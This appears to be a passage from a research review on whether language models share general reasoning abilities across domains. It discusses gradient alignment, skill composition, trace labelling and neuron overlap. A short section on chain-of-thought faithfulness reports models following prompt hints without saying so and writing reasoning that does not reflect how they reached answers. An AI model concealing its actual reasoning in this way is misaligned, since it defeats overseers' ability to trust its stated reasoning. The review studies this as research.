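where θ stands for the weights, gᵢ and gⱼ are the two gradients, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In a model with only two weights, suppose the table gradient is (2, 1) and the simulation gradient is (1, 1). The product is 3, so a table step of size 0.01 lowers the simulation loss by about 0.03. If the simulation gradient were (−1, 1), the product would be −1 and the same step would raise the loss by 0.01.

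To make this practical, Yang and colleagues take the gradients of the last four layers, compress them to 4,096 numbers and average them over recent steps. They then compare the directions of these averages by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all cosines between domains lay within 0.15 of zero. Tables had positive cosines with simulation, science and logic. Mathematics and programming had slightly negative cosines with nearly every other domain, and the most negative with each other. A shared answer format does not explain this pattern, because mathematics, table and simulation problems all require the final answer in a box.

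The estimate then helps to choose the next training domain. Each domain receives a score

S = 0.2 L + 0.8 T,

where T is its average alignment with the other domains, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. L is large when the model solves some attempts at a problem and fails others, so that it currently has something to learn. The table gives average accuracy over the six domains, from 14 tests and three training runs per method.

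| Choice of training domain | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the others | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| L only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| L and T | 33.9 | 31.3 |

The method beat the best alternative by 1.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.6 on the Llama model. The largest reported gain, 2.8 points, is over L alone on the Llama model, where L alone did worse than random choice. The improvement is small but larger than the variation between runs, so gradient alignment seems to contain some information about transfer.

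Gradient alignment does not identify what the domains share. For example, two gradients can align because both make answers longer or tidier. The estimate also covers only one small training step, and it missed at least one effect. Alignment predicted that training on the other domains would help mathematics little, and the method chose mathematics less often than random choice would, yet the Llama model's MATH score was 5.0 points higher than with random choice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a general improvement in solving checkable tasks, which would fit a shared ability, but they do not test that explanation.

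### Elementary skills within each domain

A low science score could mean that the model recalled the wrong law or made an arithmetic error. Bai and colleagues therefore tested their five elementary skills separately in mathematics, science, programming and tasks that require little reasoning. They wrote seed questions, searched public collections for similar ones and removed by hand those that needed several skills. Each combination of skill and domain has 50 to 200 questions, except that the low-reasoning tasks include no calculation.

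- A calculation question asks for the second-largest prime factor of 49,766 (it is 149).
- An enumeration question asks how many ways there are to distribute some letters among boxes of limited size.
- Simulation means following a process through time, for example a set of numbers that change every minute by a fixed rule.
- Fact-retrieval questions depend on a theorem or law, which some versions name and others leave the model to recall.
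- A diagnostic question includes a solution with a deliberate error for the model to find and correct.

A solution to any of the first three types counts as right if its final answer matches. For fact retrieval, the solution must also use the right theorem, and for diagnosis it must explicitly identify the error.

The skills are not as separate as the labels suggest. One simulation question asks for the temperature of an object that starts at 90 °C and cools for 30 minutes in surroundings at 20 °C, with a cooling constant of 0.02 per minute. A solver can recall Newton's law of cooling and compute

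T = 20 + 70e^(−0.02 × 30) ≈ 58 °C,

which is fact retrieval followed by calculation.

Bai and colleagues compared copies of Qwen3 base models that were further trained only on mathematics, some by imitating a larger Qwen3 model's solutions and others by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave more even results across the five skills, in physics as well as mathematics. Imitation roughly tripled the 4B model's diagnostic score in mathematics but lowered its scores for enumeration and simulation. In the 14B model, it lowered scores for calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. Neither method helped much on the low-reasoning tasks.

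The diagnostic gain may be partly stylistic, because the marking scheme gives credit for explicit self-checking and the model may have copied phrases like "wait, let's recheck" from its teacher. The appendix, however, describes marking based only on the final answer, in which case such phrases would not count. Imitating a teacher that wrote long solutions gave a more even profile than imitating one that wrote short solutions, so the content of the examples matters as well as the training method.

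Bai and colleagues attribute the contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning to their objectives, because both methods changed about 98% of the weights by similar total amounts. Those similar totals are hard to reconcile with the learning rates, which control how far the weights move in each update. The rate for imitation was 50 times that for reinforcement learning, over roughly the same number of updates. The larger updates might themselves have damaged some skills.

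In a 1.7B model, all five skills improved in both mathematics and physics during reinforcement learning on mathematics. We would expect this if the two subjects draw on the same skills. But the training problems mixed the skills together, so the experiment can't show that practising calculation in mathematics improves calculation in physics. Testing that would require a separate training run for each skill in each domain.

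### Composition as a shared ability

A model can have every skill a problem needs and still fail to combine them. Composition, which here means using the result of one operation as the input of the next, is therefore another candidate meta-ability. It is defined by how steps connect, so it could apply in any subject.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) test this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, g(f("abc")) is "ccbbaa". The model first learned individual functions, then practised compositions of them by reinforcement learning. Afterwards it could solve compositions it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. The improvement also carried over to a different task in which the model had not practised composition, provided it already knew that task's elementary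 operations. Next-token training on the same data had neither effect. Yuan and colleagues add in a blog post that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. In a typical problem, the model starts with [1, 2, 3] and must insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting from zero. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on such sequences also improved or preserved accuracy on single operations, but training on single insertions and deletions barely helped with sequences that mixed them. The pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

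This is somewhat surprising, because improving single steps should improve performance on whole sequences. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a sequence of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 should raise success on ten steps from 35% to 60%. He et al. suggest that a long sequence leads the model into intermediate states that single-step practice does not cover.

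In other experiments, the result depended heavily on the material. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60 to 70% success on new combinations of programming skills, up from nearly zero. Its explanation is that a programmer can join two working modules without a new line of reasoning, whereas combining two mathematical techniques may require one. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% in a 4B model and from 58.5% to 78.4% in a 30B model.

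How hard a composition is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) earlier than deeply nested ones. They had lasting trouble with expressions whose complexity lies on the right, such as 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)), possibly because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "8 −" before it has worked out what follows.

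Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to compose skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended composition to problems with three to five parts only if earlier imitation training had included two-part examples. Without these examples it produced no improvement, although the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model could solve some pairs of functions by chance, whereas the longer problems may have produced no successes to reinforce.

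Even the successful transfer may come simply from a habit of writing out intermediate results. Yuan and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning greatly changed how their model reasoned. If the model learned to write down f("abc") before applying g, the same habit would help with any chained task. Asking the model from before reinforcement learning to write out every intermediate result would show how much of the gain comes from this habit.

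### Missing ability or missing knowledge

Uneven transfer may mean that mathematics, science and logic do not require a common reasoning ability. Alternatively, they may require one, but training can bring it out only in subjects where pretraining supplied the necessary knowledge. In that case, reinforcement learning would mostly elicit what a model can already do.

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues partly supports elicitation, since composition carried over to a task whose elementary operations the model already knew. *When Domains Interact* conjectures that mathematics gained from every kind of training because Qwen3 had seen so much of it in pretraining. Yang and colleagues use the same fact to explain why training *on* mathematics helps other domains so little, since it only sharpens a skill that is already strong. These explanations could both be true, but neither study varied the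 pretraining data. Prior exposure is also easy to fit to results after the fact, because it can be used to explain both strong and weak transfer.

Knights-and-knaves puzzles are a problem for the elicitation account. They require almost no knowledge beyond what it means to lie or tell the truth, so a general improvement in deduction should be especially clear there. Yet mathematics training raised logic accuracy only from 21% to 30%. Defenders of a shared ability could reply that the model lacked a procedure, such as assuming that one character is honest and looking for a contradiction. But that reply counts as knowledge much of what a deductive meta-ability was supposed to provide.

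An invented subject would separate the two accounts better, because it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Suppose researchers make up a chemistry with 40 substances and rules for how they react. They give half the copies of a model texts that state these rules, without worked problems, and the other half equally long texts about something else. Within each half, they then train some copies on mathematics and reward others only for format. Finally, they test all the copies on questions that require several steps of deduction about the invented substances.

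| Invented accuracy (%) | Rewards for format | Mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated texts | 10 | 11 |
| Read the chemistry rules | 22 | 34 |

In this example, mathematics training adds 12 points for copies that know the rules and only 1 for the others, which would support the idea of a shared ability that depends on domain knowledge. If it added nothing in either row, and a separate quiz confirmed that the copies remembered the rules, a shared ability would look much less likely. The researchers should also put the rules in the prompt for copies that never read them. If missing facts were the only obstacle, this should restore most of the gain from mathematics training. If the gain appeared only after the copies had studied worked problems in the invented chemistry, that would suggest an ability specific to the domain.

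## Kinds of step counted in written reasoning

When training in one subject improves a model's scores in another, the scores don't show what the model now does differently. To find out, many researchers count steps in its chains of thought, such as checking a result or giving up on a failed approach. A kind of step that is associated with success in algebra, law and medicine would be a candidate for a meta-ability.

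### Labelling a trace

Researchers studying written chains of thought, called traces, first decide which kinds of step to look for. Some derive the categories from the traces themselves. For *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two experienced programmers read 725 traces from five models, noted what happened in each and grouped their notes into categories. They then labelled another 425 traces independently to see how well they agreed.

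Keyword search is the way to label passages that takes the least computation. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits each trace at its blank lines and counts a piece as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) instead gives a language model the trace and a list of definitions, and has it assign each sentence to one definition or to none.

Suppose a model playing Countdown has to make 45 from 4, 6, 7 and 9. The table labels the steps of an invented solution with four common categories.

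| Passage | Label |
|---|---|
| "45 is 9 × 5, so I can work back from there." | Backward chaining |
| "First I need to make 5 from 4, 6 and 7." | Subgoal setting |
| "6 + 7 − 4 = 9." | None |
| "That isn't 5." | Verification |
| "Adding 6 was a mistake. I'll subtract it: 4 + 7 − 6 = 5." | Backtracking |
| "9 × 5 = 45, and I've used each number once." | Verification |

This trace has two verifications and one of each other kind of step. Another labeller could reasonably treat the first two passages as one step. The labels don't match the kinds of inference in Hu and colleagues' triad. Both verifications are deductions, and the first passage looks a little like abduction because it proposes something that would produce the target.

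Researchers usually measure agreement between two labellers by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share we would expect by chance, given how often each uses the label. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model labelled the same 56 steps. The person marked 8 of them as "Reasoning" and the model marked 18, with a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that they agreed on 38 steps, or 67.9%, but chance alone would give 62.8%. They both chose "Reasoning" for only four steps.

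Labellers agree much more on some labels. The two programmers reached a kappa of 0.71. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a language model's labels agreed with human ones at 0.64 to 0.84 for categories such as overthinking, but agreement on "Missing Logic" was below 0.3, and the researchers dropped that label. This is discouraging for the study of inference, since applying "Missing Logic" probably requires judging whether one step follows from another.

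### Teaching four behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the four labels in the table to study why some models gain more from reinforcement learning than others. They trained two base models, each with about three billion weights, on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Qwen showed more of all four behaviours even before training, according to counts by GPT-4o-mini. The two models also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that the behaviours caused the gap in scores.

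Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama these behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown games in a prescribed style, and Llama learned to imitate 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. One set of solutions used all four behaviours, another used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. Llama then improved substantially, and with the right examples it matched or exceeded Qwen. In two controls, the example chains were either empty or filled with meaningless placeholders to the same length as the real ones. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% in both, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. But all five sets included backtracking, so we don't know whether any other behaviour would have been enough without it.

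In another condition, Llama was trained on solutions that showed the four behaviours but all ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as it had with correct solutions. This bears on meta-abilities because the wrong solutions should have helped less if Llama had mainly been learning which combinations of numbers work. Both sets of solutions showed a way of searching that could be useful in many subjects: try something, compare the result with the goal and change course. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen this procedure, but only because the model already used it, since a model that never backtracks cannot be rewarded for backtracking.

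The result could still reflect a task-specific skill, because Llama learned and practised the behaviours on the same game. The wrong solutions may also have contained much valid reasoning, since a solver can calculate correctly, notice that 9 is not 5, and still fail to find the answer. A stricter test would keep phrases like "this doesn't work" but attach them to the wrong steps. If Llama improved just as much, the wording or layout would matter more than the inference.

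Gandhi and colleagues provide more evidence about transfer in a follow-up experiment. They selected mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours and others that contained few of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. After training on the first set, Llama matched Qwen-2.5-3B's improvement on Countdown, while training on the second helped little. Behaviours from general mathematical text seem to have carried over to the game. But the rewriting instructions explicitly asked for the behaviours only in the first set, so the sets may also have differed in style. Countdown is also fairly close to mathematics.

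### Twenty-eight elements in models and people

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) drew on cognitive science for a much longer list of 28 elements: four properties of valid reasoning (such as logical coherence), five meta-cognitive controls (such as self-awareness), seven ways of organising knowledge (such as by cause or time) and twelve operations (such as verification, backtracking and backward chaining). Forward chaining, or reasoning from known facts towards a goal, is close to deduction, and abstraction from specific cases is close to induction. Nothing on the list clearly corresponds to abduction.

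The revised version of their study covers 192,212 traces from 18 models, although 18,000 of these are curated solutions to picture problems rather than a single model's own reasoning. GPT-4.1 scored every trace 0, 1 or 2 for each element. Thirteen of the 16 text models made meaningful use of at least 25 elements. This may not show a shared repertoire, because the labels are general by design. GPT-4.1 will label both checking a sum and checking a legal citation as verification, even if a model uses quite separate skills for them.

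To compare models with people, Li and colleagues had 236 participants think aloud while solving some of 30 problems, which produced 1,346 usable traces. Fifteen models each solved all 30. Longer traces contain more elements, and the models' traces were longer, with a median of 475 words against 326. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted each score s for the length w of its trace:

s′ = s × log 368 / log w,

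where 368 words is the median length of all the traces. This multiplies the scores of a 100-word trace by 1.28 and those of a 1,000-word trace by 0.86. The table gives average adjusted scores for some of the elements.

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Selective attention | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
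| Breaking a problem into parts | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The first three elements and compositionality (building complex ideas from simpler ones) were most clearly associated with success in both groups. Li and colleagues suggest that these elements reflect what the problems require of any reasoner. That would be consistent with a small set of shared abilities, but GPT-4.1 both identified the elements and judged whether the answers were correct. If it is biased towards clear, well-organised text, it might find more elements in such text and also be more likely to mark the answer correct.

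People's reasoning was much less coherent when they were wrong, with an average of 1.02 for logical coherence compared with 1.81 when they were right. In models the difference was less than 0.2, so incoherence is a weaker sign of a mistake. Models also checked their work less on open-ended problems. Their verification score was 0.76 lower on case analyses with several defensible answers than on mathematical story problems, while people's was only 0.16 lower. Li and colleagues connect this with training on problems that have checkable answers. If they are right, checking in these models is partly tied to one type of task.

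Li and colleagues then tried to use the structure of successful traces to improve new answers. On two of the problem types they examined, successful traces tended to start by picking out the relevant features, whereas typical traces started deriving consequences at once. For each problem type, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a successful sequence of seven elements into instructions, which they put before the problem. The average accuracy of the five strongest models rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. These models gained 9.7 points on open-ended problems overall and 18.8 on dilemmas in particular. The middle five hardly changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points. On logic puzzles, the average over all 15 models fell by 5.7 points.

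Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they do not use unless prompted. But the instructions for dilemmas contained 1,215 words of fairly specific advice, and the study did not compare them with equally long instructions in another order. Dilemmas also have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote the instructions. Some of the gain may come from making the responses more like Claude's.

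### Wording, difficulty and length

A labeller that relies on phrases can count inferences the model never made. A model may write "suppose x is even" and never use the assumption, but a keyword search would still record a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues' count of inference types had a similar weakness, since it treated "therefore" as a sign of induction. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is stricter, counting a step as reflection only if it explicitly monitors or revises the model's own reasoning. Even that category may be too broad, because *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) separates reviewing a solution for errors from asking "what if" and from changing strategy, and reports that these forms of reflection behave quite differently.

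Counts can also miss reasoning that a model doesn't write out. Late in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. A count of explicit verifications would fall, even though the model was presumably still comparing each result with the target.

The difficulty of the problems can reverse the relationship between a kind of step and success. In Li and colleagues' large collection, backtracking on algorithmic problems was associated with failure, even though teaching Llama to backtrack had improved its results on Countdown. These invented figures show how both findings could be true.

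| Problems | Correct with backtracking | Correct without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 42 of 90 (47%) | 85 of 110 (77%) |

Backtracking is correlated with success among problems of similar difficulty but with failure across all problems, because the model backtracks mostly on hard ones. Comparing attempts at the same problem would remove this effect. Length would still confound the comparison, since a model that gets stuck writes more and has more opportunities to produce every kind of step.

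### Whether the text reflects the computation

Even a perfectly labelled trace might not describe how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written chain. In unfaithful reasoning, that influence bypasses the chain, which may look sensible and fit the answer without having produced it.

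Researchers test for shortcuts by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that a colleague thinks the answer is B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, so results from easy questions may not apply to hard ones.

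Other tests examine single steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step affects the final answer. About 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, had almost no effect. Across the models tested, the steps with almost no effect included some self-checks, which a frequency study would still count as verification. But a step with no effect isn't necessarily fake, because checking a correct answer should normally leave it unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections mostly confirm the existing answer and improve accuracy only slightly, but are helpful in training data. This may explain why Llama could benefit from imitating checks, even if few of them changed an answer.

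A model can also settle on an answer without any sign of it in the text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer at each step. In one trace from Llama 3.1 8B, that probability jumped from 0.12 to 0.67 at a step that began "Substituting x=3 into the equation". The paper classifies this as hidden reasoning. The substitution could have been the decisive move, so the example is not conclusive, but someone who labelled the step as routine algebra would have missed its importance.

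### Testing a label by intervention

From traces alone, researchers can learn which kinds of step a model writes, how they vary with subject or training, and whether they predict success. To find out whether a step *causes* success, they have to change something. Gandhi and colleagues changed the training examples, while Li and colleagues propose changing the outcome of a verification step and checking whether the answer changes.

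In the invented Countdown trace, a researcher could replace the last check with "this is 3 too low" and let the model continue. The model might look for another solution, ignore the remark or correct it. The researcher could then make similar changes to checks in traces about a contract dispute and a medical diagnosis. If the model acted on the altered checks only in arithmetic, it would be misleading to give the checks in all three traces the same label.

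If the model responded the same way in every subject, that would be evidence for a shared habit of using written checks, but separate circuits could still produce that response in each subject. Telling these possibilities apart requires intervening on the model's components or activations. For example, *ReflCtrl* controls how much a model reflects by altering its activations, and other researchers have found vectors that induce backtracking.

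## Neurons and circuits shared between tasks

If a model checks a sum and a legal citation with the same neurons, disabling those neurons should harm both kinds of check. To test this, researchers first have to find the neurons that matter for each task, and a model with 24 billion weights can have over a million neurons. They can then count how many neurons two tasks share, or disable the neurons they found with one task and see how the model does on another. The results depend heavily on how they choose the neurons.

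### Contrast localisation

Neuroscientists often look for the brain regions behind a mental process by contrast localisation. They record activity while volunteers do a task that requires the process and a similar task that doesn't, then compare the recordings. For reasoning about other minds, the usual contrast is between stories about a person with a false belief and stories about a photograph that no longer matches reality.

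Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this method to 11 language models and five that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They gave each model ten stories of each kind and recorded the numbers that every layer outputs, which they call units. The units with the strongest contrast between the two kinds of story were candidates for social reasoning. A second contrast, between hard and easy additions and subtractions, produced candidates for mathematical reasoning. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the model on existing benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with the 1% of units that had the lowest activation and with 15 random sets of units per model.

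Disabling the top units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling the comparison sets. On the MATH benchmark, disabling the least active units lowered scores significantly more than disabling the top ones. Disabling the arithmetic units also lowered scores on all three tests of social reasoning more than disabling the units found with the stories.

This last result is weak evidence that mathematics and social reasoning share units. The top units did no better than the comparison sets, so the method probably did not find the units that matter for either. A unit might be more active on hard sums only because the numbers are longer, without influencing the answer. A unit with low activation may still matter, because a strongly negative value may count as low, and setting it to zero is then a large change.

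### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer. It starts from two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 = 101 and 86 + 16 = 102. Activation patching would copy one neuron's activation from the first problem into a run on the second, and measure how far the model's preference moves from 102 towards 101. Doing this for every neuron would take a separate run for each, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

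attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i on each problem, and m measures how strongly the model's output favors the original answer over the alternative. The last factor is the gradient, which is how much m changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. The calculation needs only one run on each problem and one backward pass for the gradients. The table shows three invented neurons.

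| Neuron | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons A and C both distinguish the problems, but only A affects the answer. A contrast localiser could easily select C.

Attribution patching gives neuron B no credit, although the answer depends on it, because its activation is the same on both problems. A neuron that represents "add these numbers" would behave this way. The method therefore finds the neurons that represent the difference between two problems, which may be only some of the neurons the model needs to solve either one. The estimate can also be wrong when a neuron's effect is not proportional to its activation. If a neuron affects the answer only above some threshold, its gradient below the threshold is zero, and so is its estimated effect.

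### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* applies attribution patching to 46 tasks in four domains that engage different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks involve language, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "the keys". Twenty involve formal reasoning, with nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in programming and simple algorithms. Nine test physical reasoning, for example about whether charcoal absorbs or reflects light, and nine test social reasoning, for example about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

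The researchers used six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They kept only pairs of problems where the model answered both versions correctly. For each task, they summed the attributions over all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

They compared these sets by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

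J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On average, the overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These percentages look small, but random sets would overlap far less. If each set contains a fraction p of all neurons, chance puts p² of them in both sets and 2p − p² in at least one, so the expected overlap is

J = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For p = 0.1%, the expected overlap between two random sets is about 0.05%. The published averages are raw overlaps, so we can compare them directly with this figure. Tasks in the same domain overlap about 260 times as much as random sets, and tasks in different domains about 60 times as much. In the smallest model, Mistral-Small-24B, each task's set has 1,311 neurons, and two random sets of this size would share one or two. The model's average overlaps are 11.1% within a domain, or roughly 260 shared neurons, and 3.2%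 between domains, or roughly 80.

The overlap between domains could be evidence of a general ability, but it could also arise because the method favours neurons that are active and influential just before the answer. If each task's set were drawn at random from the same 1.7% of neurons, the overlap would already be 3.0%. These neurons might help to produce any answer. The extra overlap within domains is harder to explain this way, because the pool would have to differ from one domain to another.

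### Disabling one task's neurons during another

To test whether the shared neurons matter for both tasks, the researchers took the neurons found with one task and changed their activations while the model worked on another. For example, they might find a set of neurons with syllogisms and test it on addition. The model reads 86 + 15, but the researchers give the selected neurons the activations they would have on 86 + 16. If the model answers 102 instead of 101, neurons that matter for syllogisms also carry information that matters for addition.

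This produced the average accuracy losses mentioned earlier, 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 between domains. The next table breaks them down.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
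| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because its 20 tasks provide 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If each domain had equal weight, the average loss would be 19.1 points, which is still much larger than the loss between domains. All six models showed the same pattern.

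The size of the losses depends on how the neurons are disturbed. Replacing their activations with those from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average values instead reduced the loss from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses between domains, but the smaller numbers suggest that the model can usually answer without the normal contribution of the selected neurons, perhaps because other neurons carry enough of the same information.

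The separation between domains also weakens as the sets grow. The next table gives overlaps averaged over the six models and losses for Qwen2.5-32B alone. The chance column is calculated from the formula above.

| Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Loss within domains | Loss between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
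| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The most influential neurons are fairly specific to a domain. But when the set is widened to 5% of neurons, disturbing it lowers scores in other domains by almost 17 points. The model might have a specialised core for each domain and a wider set of neurons that all the domains use. That wider set might include neurons used to read the question or state the answer, so the overlap doesn't necessarily reflect shared reasoning.

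### Vocabulary, answers and near-duplicates

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. In the first of two tests of this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that can handle the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. If vocabulary alone explained the overlap, GPT-2 small should also have shown four domains. It separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

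This control is weaker than it seems because GPT-2 mostly ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little difference for attribution patching to trace. The comparison suggests that the four groups appear only in a model that can distinguish the versions. It doesn't show whether such a model uses one method throughout a domain or many narrow ones.

For the second control, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were and checked how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78. Groups based on prompts scored 0.12 using word frequency and 0.39 using a network trained to judge sentence similarity. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, although this effect was much smaller with the sentence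 network than with the other measures.

All these measures compare the prompts, not the answers. The researchers scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a model may already be preparing its output. Most of the formal tasks have numerical answers, including many in arithmetic and some in programming. Neurons that make "101" more likely than "102" could matter for all of these, whatever the calculation. Comparing arithmetic problems that have numerical answers with ones that have yes-or-no answers would help separate these explanations.

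Some of the tasks are also closely related. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use addition or multiplication, two or three numbers, and digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "those". High overlap among such tasks is unsurprising on any of the four accounts of reasoning. The overlap between mathematics and programming is more informative, and the researchers report that it was substantially higher than the overlap between, say, mathematics and physical reasoning.

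The problem pairs are a serious limitation for deduction in particular. In three of the four logic tasks, the alternative version replaces "Which is right?" with "Which is wrong?" and keeps the same premises. For example, a model reads "U or W" and "not U", and must choose between W and not-W. It has to derive W in both versions. A neuron that represented "W is true" could have the same activation in both and would then get no credit, like neuron B in the invented example. The method would instead find neurons that reflect which question the model has to answer. The overlap between these logic tasks and the others is therefore weak evidence about whether deduction has neurons of its own.

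### Arithmetic in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied a narrower kind of reuse. They gave 13 base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits, English, Spanish and Italian, such as "44 + 22 =" and "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa". To find the relevant neurons, they compared each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. This can identify neurons that represent the operation, which a comparison of 86 + 15 with 86 + 16 would miss.

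The models usually got the Italian problems wrong, so the neurons that favour the correct answer might not be the ones a model uses. De Varda and colleagues therefore traced each model's preference for its own answer, right or wrong. They defined the numeric circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution on problems written in digits.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the numeric circuit | Multiple of chance |
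|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 29 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 16 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 14 |

Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005 (0.01 / 1.99). At the observed overlaps, English problems share about a quarter of their top neurons with problems in digits, and Italian problems share about an eighth. English had the most overlap and Italian the least in every model.

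Across 13 models, those whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit tended to be better at English arithmetic, with a correlation of 0.75 (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.9). Larger models might have both more overlap and better accuracy for separate reasons.

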